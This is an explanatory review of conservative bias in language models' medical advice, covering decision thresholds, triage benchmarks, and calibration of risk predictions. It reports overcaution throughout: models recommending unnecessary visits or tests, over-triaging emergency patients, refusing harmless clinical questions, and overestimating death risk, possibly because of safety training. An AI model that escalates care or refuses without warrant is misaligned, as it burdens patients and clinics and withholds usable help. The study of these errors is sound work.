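# Conservative Bias and Over-Alignment in the Medical Reasoning of Language Models

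## Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text to produce more text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Patients ask these assistants whether a symptom needs a doctor, and clinicians use them for help with diagnoses and paperwork. Conservative bias is a systematic tendency to give the answer that seems safest, by predicting disease, calling for urgent care or adding a test more often than the patient's case warrants. Some researchers blame the training that makes assistants safe, a hypothesis called over-alignment.

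A cautious answer isn't necessarily biased. Doctors send many people to hospital who turn out to be fine, and they are often right to do so. Telling good caution from bad requires a few concepts from medical statistics and decision theory.

### Misses and false alarms

An assistant can make two kinds of error about whether a patient needs emergency care. A false negative, or miss, occurs when the patient needs emergency care but the assistant advises staying at home. If the assistant recommends emergency care to a patient who doesn't need it, the error is a false positive, or false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that the assistant catches. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it correctly identifies as such, and the false-positive rate is one minus specificity.

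An assistant can have high sensitivity or high specificity and still be useless. Sending everybody to hospital gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, and some real systems come close to that. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, a test on real cases, gpt-4.5-preview identified every case that needed medical care but none of those where self-care would have been enough. o4-mini-high had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 49%.

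In triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, the same errors are called under-triage and over-triage. Under-triage sends a patient to less urgent care than needed, and over-triage sends a patient to more urgent care than needed. Published rates depend on the denominator. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, followed 281,268 injured adults in Ontario and reported an over-triage rate of 12.3%, meaning the share of all patients with minor injuries who went straight to a trauma center. Those same 28,494 patients made up 52.9% of everyone who arrived directly at trauma centers.

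Tests of language models often use another denominator. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scored models on 527 clear cases with four levels of urgency and counted over-triage as a share of all of them. Since 262 of those cases were at the highest level and could not be over-triaged, the maximum possible over-triage rate was about 50%.

A deeper problem with sensitivity and specificity is that they describe how a test behaves when the truth is already known, while a clinician has the test result and needs to infer the truth. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) states, "Sensitivity and specificity do not inform clinical decisions." Suppose 1,000 people write to an assistant and 20 of them have a real emergency. With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, the assistant flags 17 of the 20, but it also flags 98 of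 the other 980. A person it flags therefore has a 17 in 115 chance of having a real emergency, or about 15%.

### Deriving the threshold

Is 15% enough to send someone to hospital? That depends on how bad the two errors are. Write p for the probability of an emergency, C_FN for the cost of a false negative and C_FP for the cost of a false positive, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Referring the patient is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Sending the patient home is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Referral is the cheaper choice when

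(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is r times worse, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r). The unit of harm, whether money, days of illness or regret, does not affect the threshold.

Two American physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, introduced the idea in 1975 for the choice between treating and not treating. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends it to other decisions, including referral to a higher level of care. Medical researchers usually write the formula in terms of benefit and harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who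 doesn't. A false negative loses B and a false positive causes H, so B/H is the cost ratio.

Among 100 patients like the one with the 15% chance, about 15 need a referral and 85 don't. If a missed case is 10 times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, sending everyone home does 15 × 10 = 150 units of harm and referring everyone does 85, so referral is better. If the two errors are equally harmful, sending everyone home does only 15 units of harm and is the better choice. The two options do equal harm when a missed case is 85/15, or about 5.7, times as harmful as an unnecessary referral.

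| Cost of a miss : cost of a false alarm | Decision threshold | Patient with a 15% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 1.0% | refer |
| 10:1 | 9.1% | refer |
| 5:1 | 16.7% | send home |
| 1:1 | 50% | send home |
| 1:10 | 90.9% | send home |

In a real clinic, the doctor can also gather more information before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease when a test is available but carries risks. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them. An assistant that suggests another test is therefore following the theory if the patient's probability of disease lies between the thresholds, but the suggestion is excessive if it lies outside them.

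The formula doesn't specify how to set the cost ratio, and medicine has no settled way of finding it. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the threshold depends on how ill the patient is and how much weight individual clinicians and informed patients give each risk, and attempts to measure it have produced no consensus on method. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the classic thresholds have often seemed implausibly far from what doctors do. They suspect that doctors don't reason by expected costs and that people misapply the model, for instance by using the same outcome to define both the disease and its cost.

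### When a false alarm is the right answer

In the earlier example of a hundred patients with a 15% chance each, the right policy at 10:1 refers all of them, and 85 of those referrals will prove unnecessary even though nobody has made a mistake. Health systems write this kind of tolerance into their rules. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) cites targets for American trauma systems of at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage. An ambulance service that took a third of its lightly injured patients to trauma centers would meet the over-triage target.

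A count of false alarms therefore can't show that a model is too cautious. That judgment needs a standard, either a stated trade-off between the two kinds of error or the evidence about the patient. If a missed case is counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm, a model that refers a patient with a 3% chance of having the condition is too cautious. If the evidence supports a 3% chance and the model estimates 30%, the estimate is wrong whatever trade-off anyone prefers. Without either standard, calling a model "too cautious" mostly expresses the speaker's own preferences, and those vary for good reasons. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, point out that a crowded city emergency department and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different trade-offs.

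The costs chosen for errors can determine which model looks best. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026), a test from the Nigerian company Iyawo Health, assigned costs to the errors of three language models on 200 synthetic fever cases. When missing an emergency was catastrophic and over-referral had a low cost, a rule that refers every patient at once beat all three models. When over-referral had a high cost, the best performer was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had put 77 of the 100 emergencies one level too low. The exact costs deserve little trust. Half the cases were emergencies, which favors constant referral, and by the paper's cost table for its "balanced" scenario, referring everyone would cost 1.20 per patient, less than the 1.86 it reports for that scenario's winner. The dependence on costs still holds, because it follows from the threshold formula.

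### Ranking patients and putting numbers on them

A model that gives probabilities can work with any threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the model's sensitivity against its false-positive rate as the threshold falls from 100% to zero. It starts in the corner where the model flags nobody and ends in the corner where it flags everybody. A model's operating point is its sensitivity and false-positive rate in actual use.

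Models tested on the same patients can have very different operating points. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), a study of appendicitis in children, the medical model MedGemma-4b-it had a specificity of 88.8% and missed 40 children who had the disease. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 36. An older open model, OASST-Pythia-12b, predicted appendicitis for nearly everyone, which gave it a sensitivity of 98.8% but a specificity of 2.6%, with 113 false alarms. Its tendency to favor one output regardless of the input is called prediction bias.

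The best operating point depends on how common the condition is as well as how harmful each kind of error is. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) states that the slope of the ROC curve at the best point equals harm over benefit, divided by the odds of the outcome (the chance that it occurs over the chance that it doesn't). If missing an emergency is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm and 2% of patients are emergencies, the slope is 0.1 × 49 = 4.9, so an extra percentage point of false alarms is worth accepting only if it adds at least 4.9 points of sensitivity. If half the patients are emergencies, the slope is 0.1, and far more false alarms are worth accepting. The probability threshold is 9.1% in both cases, but the number of patients above it differs.

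Discrimination is the ability to rank sicker patients above healthier ones. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is a different property. If a model is well calibrated, about 15 in 100 of the patients to whom it assigns a 15% chance of having the condition will turn out to have it.

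A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, and this can make its decisions too conservative. Suppose a model doubles the true odds of an emergency for every patient. The patients' ranking doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. But a patient with a true risk of 6% now gets an estimate of about 11%, and at a 10:1 cost ratio the model refers a patient who should have stayed at home. A perfectly calibrated model with a cost ratio of 20:1 would make the same decision for every patient. Someone who sees only the decisions therefore can't tell whether a model overestimates risk or gives more weight to misses.

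On 576 written test cases, the models that Yamin and colleagues plotted had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, yet most of the models in the study produced poorly calibrated probabilities. Asking a model separately for its probability and its decision makes it possible to estimate the relative weight its choices give to the two kinds of error. Verbal labels make a model's estimates even harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues note that a low probability may count as "high" risk if a miss is harmful enough, so a "high risk" label without a number combines an estimate with a value judgment.

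### How an assistant is made

To build an assistant, developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The model gets most of its medical knowledge at this stage. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), an essay on health assistants, stresses that the model also absorbs the values and associations implicit in the text, and that selecting "high-quality" text is already a value judgment. A pretrained model only continues documents, so developers next teach it to answer questions by training it on examples of requests with good responses, which is called instruction training.

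Safety training follows, usually together with training for helpfulness. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that the second model scores its answers higher. Another version replaces many of the human choices with those of a model that follows a written list of principles, often called a constitution. *Alignment Plausibility* welcomes the move to written principles but warns that alignment may end up supervising itself. Neither version requires anyone to state how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral, but the people or models comparing answers make that judgment implicitly whenever they prefer a careful answer to a reassuring one.

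### Three forms of caution, and a word with two meanings

People use "caution" to describe three behaviors in an assistant, which need different measurements. An assistant may overstate risk, giving too high a probability or predicting disease where the evidence points to health. It may over-recommend care, sending a patient to a clinic or a laboratory when the risk, correctly estimated, doesn't justify it given the harms and expenses that apply. It may also refuse to answer, or hedge so heavily that the user gets nothing usable.

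A model may estimate risk well and still send everyone to a doctor, and a refusal contains no estimate at all. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied over-recommendation in *Sense and Sensitivity*. Without needing to ask for a probability, they compared five models with practicing physicians and found that most of the models made more "overburden" errors, or unnecessary escalations of care, than the physicians did. *CLINIC* (2025) tested refusal with harmless clinical questions that contain alarming phrases such as "kill cancer cells". Refusing such a question protects no one. If the person asking has a real emergency, a refusal or a vague answer may act as a false negative, even if it sounds careful.

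The word "conservative" is confusing because researchers use it in opposite senses. Gabriel and Olawuyi use "Conservative Escalation Bias" to mean referring too many patients. In *SUP-MIMIC*, a test built from intensive-care records, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use conservative bias to mean a lean toward "healthy" that leads to missed diagnoses. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, asked models to find mistakes in clinical notes. In their "conservative" prompt, they told the model to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. Outside medicine, Aguda, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models*, use the term for models that fall back on the label "no relation" when asked how two things in a text are connected.

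Each usage describes falling back on the answer that seems to carry the least blame. That answer is often the empty label in a labelling task, and usually advice to see a doctor when a patient is worried. But evidence of one tendency is not evidence of the other, and a reader who goes by titles alone could easily count SUP-MIMIC as support for the claim that models over-predict disease. From here on, conservative bias means predicting more risk or recommending more care than the case warrants, unless the text says otherwise.

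## Over-recommending care in triage and patient advice

Researchers noticed the tendency within two years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (2024) compared two OpenAI models with resident physicians on 1,000 emergency-department visits that reflected the hospital's real rates of admission, imaging and antibiotic prescription. The physicians' recommendations on admission matched what had happened in 83% of cases, compared with 43% to 58% for GPT-4-turbo, depending on the prompt, and 29% to 53% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4-turbo was also less accurate than the physicians on imaging (74% against 79%), but more accurate on antibiotics (83% against 78%). Other publications described such errors as overcautious. *A Practical Guide to the Utilization of ChatGPT in the Emergency Department* (2025), a review,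 noted very high sensitivity and low specificity in one study of imaging advice, and linked this to ChatGPT's "tendency toward caution" in earlier triage studies. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* (2025) called GPT-4's frequent overestimates of the need for admission a "conservative bias". Those models are now obsolete, but studies from 2026 found similar errors in many of their successors.

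### Visits, tests and self-care

Gourabathina and colleagues compared models with doctors on 1,954 cases. Some were posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where clinicians answer medical questions, and others were cancer patients' messages, short primary-care scenarios and exam questions. The researchers also rewrote the cases with a different gender or tone, which brought the total to 6,232 scenarios. Five models produced 226,191 responses, and ten practicing physicians made 7,356 annotations on about 2,450 of the scenarios.

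For each scenario, the physicians and the models answered three yes/no questions. Should the patient self-manage at home? Should the patient come to a clinic, urgent care or the emergency department? Does the patient need a test, scan, referral or other medical resource? The first two answers can both be yes, because a patient can manage at home while waiting for an appointment. Three physicians read each original case, and their majority vote set the correct answer.

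The study used two error rates. The "harm" rate covers missed care, such as recommending self-care to someone who needs more. The "overburden" rate covers unnecessary escalation, including rejecting self-care that would have been enough. Most of the models had a higher overburden rate than the physicians.

The paper plots these rates without listing them, but its tables allow an approximate reconstruction. They give each model's accuracy and its balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If q is the share of cases in which the physicians' majority wanted a visit, then

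accuracy = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × specificity

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

On each of the three questions, one answer is correct in about 85% of cases. For visits that answer is almost certainly "yes", so q is about 0.85. Llama-3.3-70B had an accuracy of 89.5% and a balanced accuracy of 68.6% on the visit question. Solving the two equations gives a sensitivity of about 98% and a specificity of about 39%. The same calculation for the others gives these approximate error rates on the original cases:

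| Rater | Recommended a visit when none was needed | Missed a needed visit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 3% |
| Physicians | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 22% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 2% |

Only Llama behaved like a conservative model, missing almost nobody who needed to be seen and calling in most of those who didn't. MedGemma and DeepSeek made more errors of both kinds than the physicians did, which looks more like poor judgment than caution. GPT-4o made fewer of both, but was slightly more cautious than the physicians on the self-care question. The same method suggests that it rejected self-care in about 24% of the cases in which the majority accepted it, compared with 19% for individual physicians. Llama rejected self-care in about half of those cases.

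The physicians' figures are inflated because the study scored each physician against a standard that their own vote helped set. With three voters and two possible answers, at least two always agree with the majority, so the physicians' combined accuracy on these cases couldn't have fallen below 67%. The physicians also disagreed most about self-care, the boundary that matters most for over-triage. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so their exact rates may not hold for current assistants.

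### Changing the patient's tone

Averaged over the three decisions, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority in 91.7% of the original cases, while individual physicians did so in 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.11 percentage points when the researchers rewrote the forum posts and cancer patients' messages in a more "colorful" tone, mainly by adding words such as "really" and "very".

The physicians' accuracy fell too, by about five points on both sets of messages. Some of that fall may be due to ordinary disagreement between doctors rather than tone, because no physician saw two versions of the same case, so those who read the colorful version hadn't voted on the original.

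To separate tone from real changes in meaning, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite. GPT-4o's average loss under the colorful tone shrank to about five points, with the largest drop on visits, from 94.9% to 86.8%. Across all four kinds of rewrite, which also included hedged wording and changed or removed gender, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Qwen lost 13.0 and DeepSeek lost 14.2, while the physicians gained 0.8.

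Lower accuracy doesn't always mean more caution. The paper reports that rewrites often raised overburden rates, but a small change in wording can lead a model to recommend either more care or less. One patient described stomach pain after a spicy lunch. When the researchers made the wording more hesitant, all five models switched from recommending no tests or referrals to recommending some. Another patient reported a week of painful swallowing during cancer treatment. When this message was made more hesitant, four of the five models dropped both the visit and the tests that the physicians wanted.

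### Recommending care too early

Good triage nurses routinely ask patients for more information, but a yes/no question about a visit leaves out that option. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) includes it. The paper rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues, online consultations and doctors' follow-up questions, so that each patient reveals the facts over one to three messages. After each message, the right next step is to ask for information, suggest self-care or monitoring, recommend nonurgent care or recommend urgent care. For example, the right response to a patient who writes only "I feel dizzy" is to ask a question, and then to recommend emergency care if the patient reports weakness on one side of the body.

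Eleven models answered 269 messages from cases that Hua and colleagues had reserved for testing. The models wrote free text of up to about 225 words, and GPT-5.5 sorted each response into one of the four actions. The "unnecessary care" rate is how often a model recommended professional care when the message called for a question or self-care. The "missed care" rate is how often it did not recommend professional care when the message called for it. Given only the patient's words, nine of the eleven models had unnecessary-care rates above 30%, and Gemini Flash Lite had the highest, at 64.2%.

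Many of these errors shouldn't be called "unnecessary" recommendations. For 74 of the 123 test messages that didn't yet call for professional care, the correct response was to ask a question. The patient often turned out to need a clinician anyway. Across the whole benchmark, 270 of the 391 second messages call for professional care. If a response both asked a question and recommended a visit, the scoring rules also counted it as a recommendation to visit.

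*CARE-BENCH* breaks down the results of a second round of testing, in which the models also received a short instruction, by whether the patient had given enough information. When the patient hadn't, the models over-triaged 66.5% of the time. When the patient had, they over-triaged 15.9% of the time and under-triaged 17.2%. Most of the excess caution therefore came from recommending care before asking questions, rather than from overestimating the danger of well-described symptoms. Some caution remained even with enough information. Of the messages that called for self-care or monitoring, the models correctly recommended it for only 54.7% without the instruction and 45.3% with it.

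A study of lung and breathing questions supports the same conclusion, because it excluded vague questions and found little over-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026. Two respiratory physicians scored the responses without knowing which model had written each one. They used a standard that a panel of five clinicians had fixed in advance, with five levels of urgency from immediate emergency to monitoring at home.

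ChatGPT over-triaged 5.3% of the questions, Gemini 6.7% and Grok 7.3%. A third of the questions were emergencies, which cannot be over-triaged, so the rates among the remaining 100 were 8%, 10% and 11%. ChatGPT under-triaged about as often as it over-triaged (4.7% of all questions), while Gemini (9.3%) and Grok (13.3%) under-triaged more often than they over-triaged.

Both studies tested GPT-5.5. It over-triaged 34.9% of the *CARE-BENCH* messages without the added instruction, but only 5.3% of the respiratory questions. Differences in study design must explain part of the gap. Xiao and colleagues included routine educational questions, dropped candidate questions with too little clinical information, and accepted more than one level of urgency where several were reasonable. They also used the public website, while Hua and colleagues used a developer interface and cut off long answers.

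The respiratory study judged answers by a more reliable standard than *CARE-BENCH* did. GPT-5.5 drafted the *CARE-BENCH* cases and labels, and a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee reviewed them. Only 35.3% of the labels came directly from a clinician's recommendation in the source material. But real patients send vague messages, and the respiratory study can't show how models handle them.

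### A short instruction can shift the errors

The instruction in the second round of *CARE-BENCH* told the models to answer briefly and safely, to give the patient the appropriate next action now, and to ask questions only when they needed more information to decide. It improved the main overall score for ten of the eleven models, but its effect on caution varied:

| Model | Unnecessary care: without → with instruction | Missed care: without → with instruction |
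|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.8% → 35.0% | 6.2% → 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% → 48.0% | 28.8% → 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.1% → 56.9% | 23.3% → 5.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.3% → 43.1% | 47.3% → 7.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.7% → 68.3% | 23.3% → 9.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 6.5% → 14.6% | 78.8% → 63.7% |

With the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, became much less cautious and had the highest overall score of the eleven models. The percentages convert to 33 fewer unnecessary recommendations among 123 messages and 17 more missed ones among 146, so the change helped patients overall only if a missed recommendation is less than about twice as bad as an unnecessary one. Haiku also failed to recommend urgent care in 23.5% of the urgent cases, up from 15.7%.

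Haiku was the exception. The instruction increased unnecessary care in nine of the eleven models and reduced missed care in ten. GPT-5.5 made 17 more unnecessary recommendations and missed 26 fewer necessary ones, which is a net improvement if a missed recommendation is more than about 0.65 times as bad as an unnecessary one. Asking for a "safe" answer and an action to take "now" may encourage models to send the patient to a clinician instead of asking another question, but this is a guess because Hua and colleagues didn't test the parts of the instruction separately.

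Gemini Pro rarely over-referred under either condition, but it missed most of the cases that needed professional care. An average across the eleven models would hide this pattern, and a developer who chose a model only for rarely recommending unnecessary care would pick Gemini Pro.

### Real patients in a Greek emergency department

Constructed cases may be tidier or more alarming than real hospital patients. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 39,375 patients who came to a university hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. Physicians had rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Seven models received each patient's age and symptoms, plus any recorded vital signs and level of consciousness. They then chose a severity level and a clinic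 and predicted whether the patient needed admission.

On average, every model rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did. The gap was largest for Grok (0.74 of a level), followed by Qwen (0.67), Claude Sonnet 4 (0.46), Gemini 2.5 (0.38), GPT-5 Thinking (0.26), DeepSeek (0.22) and GPT-5 Instant (0.15).

A small average difference can result from large errors that cancel out. GPT-5 Instant was closest to the physicians on average but agreed with them least on individual patients, with a weighted kappa of 0.176 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). DeepSeek had a slightly larger average difference but the highest kappa, 0.467.

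The models differed in how readily they recommended admission. Qwen identified about 79% of the patients whom the physicians admitted, but it would also have admitted about 43% of those they discharged. DeepSeek and Grok also leaned toward admission, and Gemini did so slightly. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most balanced, with a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 76%. Both modes of GPT-5 erred toward discharge, and the Instant mode identified fewer than a quarter of the admitted patients.

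GPT-5 rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did but sent home many whom the physicians admitted, so a model that is cautious about urgency may not be cautious about admission. OpenAI's consumer product ChatGPT Health also erred in both directions. In a study that Hua and colleagues cite, it over-triaged 64.8% of nonurgent cases suitable for home care and under-triaged about half of the clear emergencies.

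The Greek study measured disagreement with physicians but didn't follow patients to find out who was right. The physicians could also see the patients, while the models had only the record. Staff left out vital signs mainly when a complaint was obviously minor, so the models lacked this information for patients who a physician could see looked well. That could account for some of the over-triage, although Nedos and colleagues didn't test it.

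### More treatment than the guidelines advise

Over-recommendation can also mean starting drugs too soon, but there is less evidence of this. Polus, Boczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Adherence of Free-Tier Large Language Models*, put 40 questions about the European Society of Cardiology's 2024 blood pressure guidelines to free versions of ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A physician marked 80% of ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers as correct, and 82.5% of Claude's. The researchers describe a "safety bias" toward intensive treatment in the errors and illustrate it with three questions.

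One case involved a 62-year-old man with a previous heart attack and a blood pressure of 135/85. All three models recommended drugs, although according to Polus and colleagues, the guidelines recommend trying three months of lifestyle changes first. Another case involved a pregnant woman with readings of 166/121 and 162/100. All three models recommended hospital admission, while the guidelines recommend only that doctors consider it.

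Neither example is strong evidence of a bias toward more treatment. The models' advice for the pregnant woman is compatible with the guidelines, since a doctor who considers admission may well decide on it. The question about the man asked for a yes or no on drug treatment, which left little room to discuss the order of steps, and Gemini's answer did mention lifestyle advice. In the third example, a woman with diabetes and a reading of 133/69, ChatGPT explicitly put confirmation and lifestyle changes before drugs. The models gave 23 inaccurate or incorrect answers out of 120, but the study doesn't count how many of them erred toward more treatment, so a few aggressive answers can't establish a bias.

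### The burden on clinics

None of these studies measured how unnecessary recommendations affect a clinic's spending, staff time or waiting times. Hua and colleagues cite reviews that link crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes, and they argue that needless advice to seek urgent care adds to the demand. But they didn't observe any clinic, and patients don't always follow a chatbot's advice.

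The error rates reconstructed from Gourabathina and colleagues' tables allow a rough estimate of the extra visits. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for advice, 150 of them need a visit, and everyone follows the advice. Physicians would recommend a visit to about 142 of the 150 people who need one and 85 of the 850 who don't. Llama-3.3-70B would recommend a visit to about 147 who need one and 519 who don't. Under the model's advice, the clinic would see almost three times as many people, including about five more who needed a visit.

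## Over-predicting disease and complications from patient data

Advice about whether to see a doctor combines an estimate of risk with a judgment about what to do. Prediction studies come closer to measuring the estimate alone. Researchers give a model a patient's record, ask whether the patient has a disease or how likely a complication is, and compare the answer with what happened. In several recent studies, models ranked patients by risk well but greatly overestimated the risks themselves. Other studies found small errors, or a mix of overestimates and underestimates.

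### Two ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it to write one, such as a patient's chance of death as a percentage. This works with any chatbot.

The alternative is to look at how the model chooses its words. Before it writes each token (a word or piece of a word), a model computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the answer has to be "HIGH" or "LOW", a researcher can read off the probabilities of those two words. Suppose "HIGH" has a probability of 0.45 and "LOW" has 0.15, with the rest spread over other words. The risk score is then

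0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%.

*Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) compared token probabilities with the probabilities models state in their text, using six open models and five datasets. Token probabilities had the higher AUROC in nearly every comparison, and the gap was widest for small models. Models usually rounded their stated probabilities to the nearest 10%, and sometimes gave their own answers a probability below 50%. Both kinds of probability tended to be near 0% or 100%, even when the model was wrong. But four of the five datasets were exam questions, where a probability measures confidence in an answer rather than a patient's risk.

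*TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the comparison on 3,228 intensive-care patients, asking models whether each would die in hospital. When gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, answered without reasoning first, seven values made up 75% of its stated probabilities. Its token probabilities took 1,375 different values, so they could separate patients who had the same stated probability.

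Reasoning removed that advantage. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned before answering, 72% of its explanations ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", which largely determined the answer. The token probability of its preferred answer was at least 99.98% for every patient. Researchers can instead run the model many times and count how often it predicts death, but this took about 30 runs per patient to beat a single numerical estimate stated by the model. Token probabilities are therefore most useful for models that answer without reasoning first, and many commercial models don't reveal them.

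### Four models that favored "HIGH"

Liu and colleagues used token probabilities to study a diabetes dataset in use since the 1980s. It covers 768 Pima women aged 21 or over, with eight facts about each, including age, blood glucose and body mass index. The team turned each woman's data into text and asked four open models to classify her risk of diabetes as HIGH or LOW. The basic prompt included nothing about the consequences of errors.

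All four models favored HIGH. In the dataset, 268 women (35%) had the diabetes label. The last two columns of the table apply each model's error rates to populations where 35% and 5% have diabetes.

| Model | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True alarms at 35% prevalence | True alarms at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.72 | 42% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.51 | 48% | 8% |
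| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.95 | 0.62 | 45% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.53 | 48% | 8% |

Llama-3.1-70B's rates mean that it flagged about 249 of the 268 women with diabetes and 265 of the 500 without. About 48% of the women it flagged had diabetes. If a clinic used it to screen 1,000 people, 50 of whom had diabetes, the same rates would lead it to flag about 47 of those 50 and 504 of the other 950. Only about 8% of the people flagged would have diabetes, and the clinic would have to follow up more than half of the people it screened. The false-positive rate might be lower in a healthier population, since more of the people without diabetes would have clearly normal results.

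The models raised false alarms even though their internal computations contained information about risk. Liu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish women with diabetes from women without it, using the numbers that each model computes internally as it reads a prompt. The probe reached an AUROC of about 0.83, about as good as conventional statistical models do on this dataset. The probe learned from the true diagnoses, though, so its success doesn't show that the models could use this information themselves.

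It's also unclear whether the models overestimated anyone's risk, because a "high risk" label combines an estimate with a value judgment. The lean toward HIGH may even come from a preference for the word itself. Liu and colleagues then stated the costs explicitly, but this only sometimes moved the answers in the right direction.

A low share of true alarms isn't proof of bias either, because any imperfect predictor raises many false alarms when the condition is rare. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied a conventional warning system built into Epic's medical record software. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, occurred in 3.3% of 31,951 hospital stays. The system had an AUROC of 0.86 when the researchers scored each stay by its highest prediction, yet only 14.5% of the stays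 it flagged involved sepsis.

### Death risks far above the death rate

Numerical probabilities allow a cleaner test than labels because researchers can compare them with the number of patients who died. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedJev* with MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. MedJev is a fairly small model, adapted for medicine, that answers without reasoning first. The researchers gave it the information available 24 hours after a patient's admission and asked whether the patient would die in hospital.

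MedJev's average predicted risk of death was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. Its ranking of patients by risk was still excellent, with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.902 for XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method trained on up to 1,000 labeled patients.

The study summarizes such errors with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group patients by predicted probability, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For in-hospital death, the results were:

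| Model | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| MedJev | 0.926 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.899 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.764 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.711 | 0.02 |
| XGBoost | 0.902 | 0.01 |

A large calibration error on a rare outcome must come mostly from overestimation, even though the measure doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. A model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have an error of only 0.026 here, equal to the death rate. The same reasoning applies to Jang and colleagues' intensive-care patients, about 13% of whom died. When they estimated risk from ten repeated answers, the calibration error was 0.24 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.58 for Qwen3-14B. Underestimates could account for at most about 0.13 of either figure.

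This arithmetic also suggests an explanation other than caution. If the true risk is 2.6%, an estimate can be too low by at most 2.6 percentage points but too high by as many as 97. A model that can't estimate the risk of rare outcomes precisely will therefore tend to overestimate it. Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model with no instruction training, has an error of 0.43, which is roughly what a model would get by splitting the probability almost evenly between the two answers.

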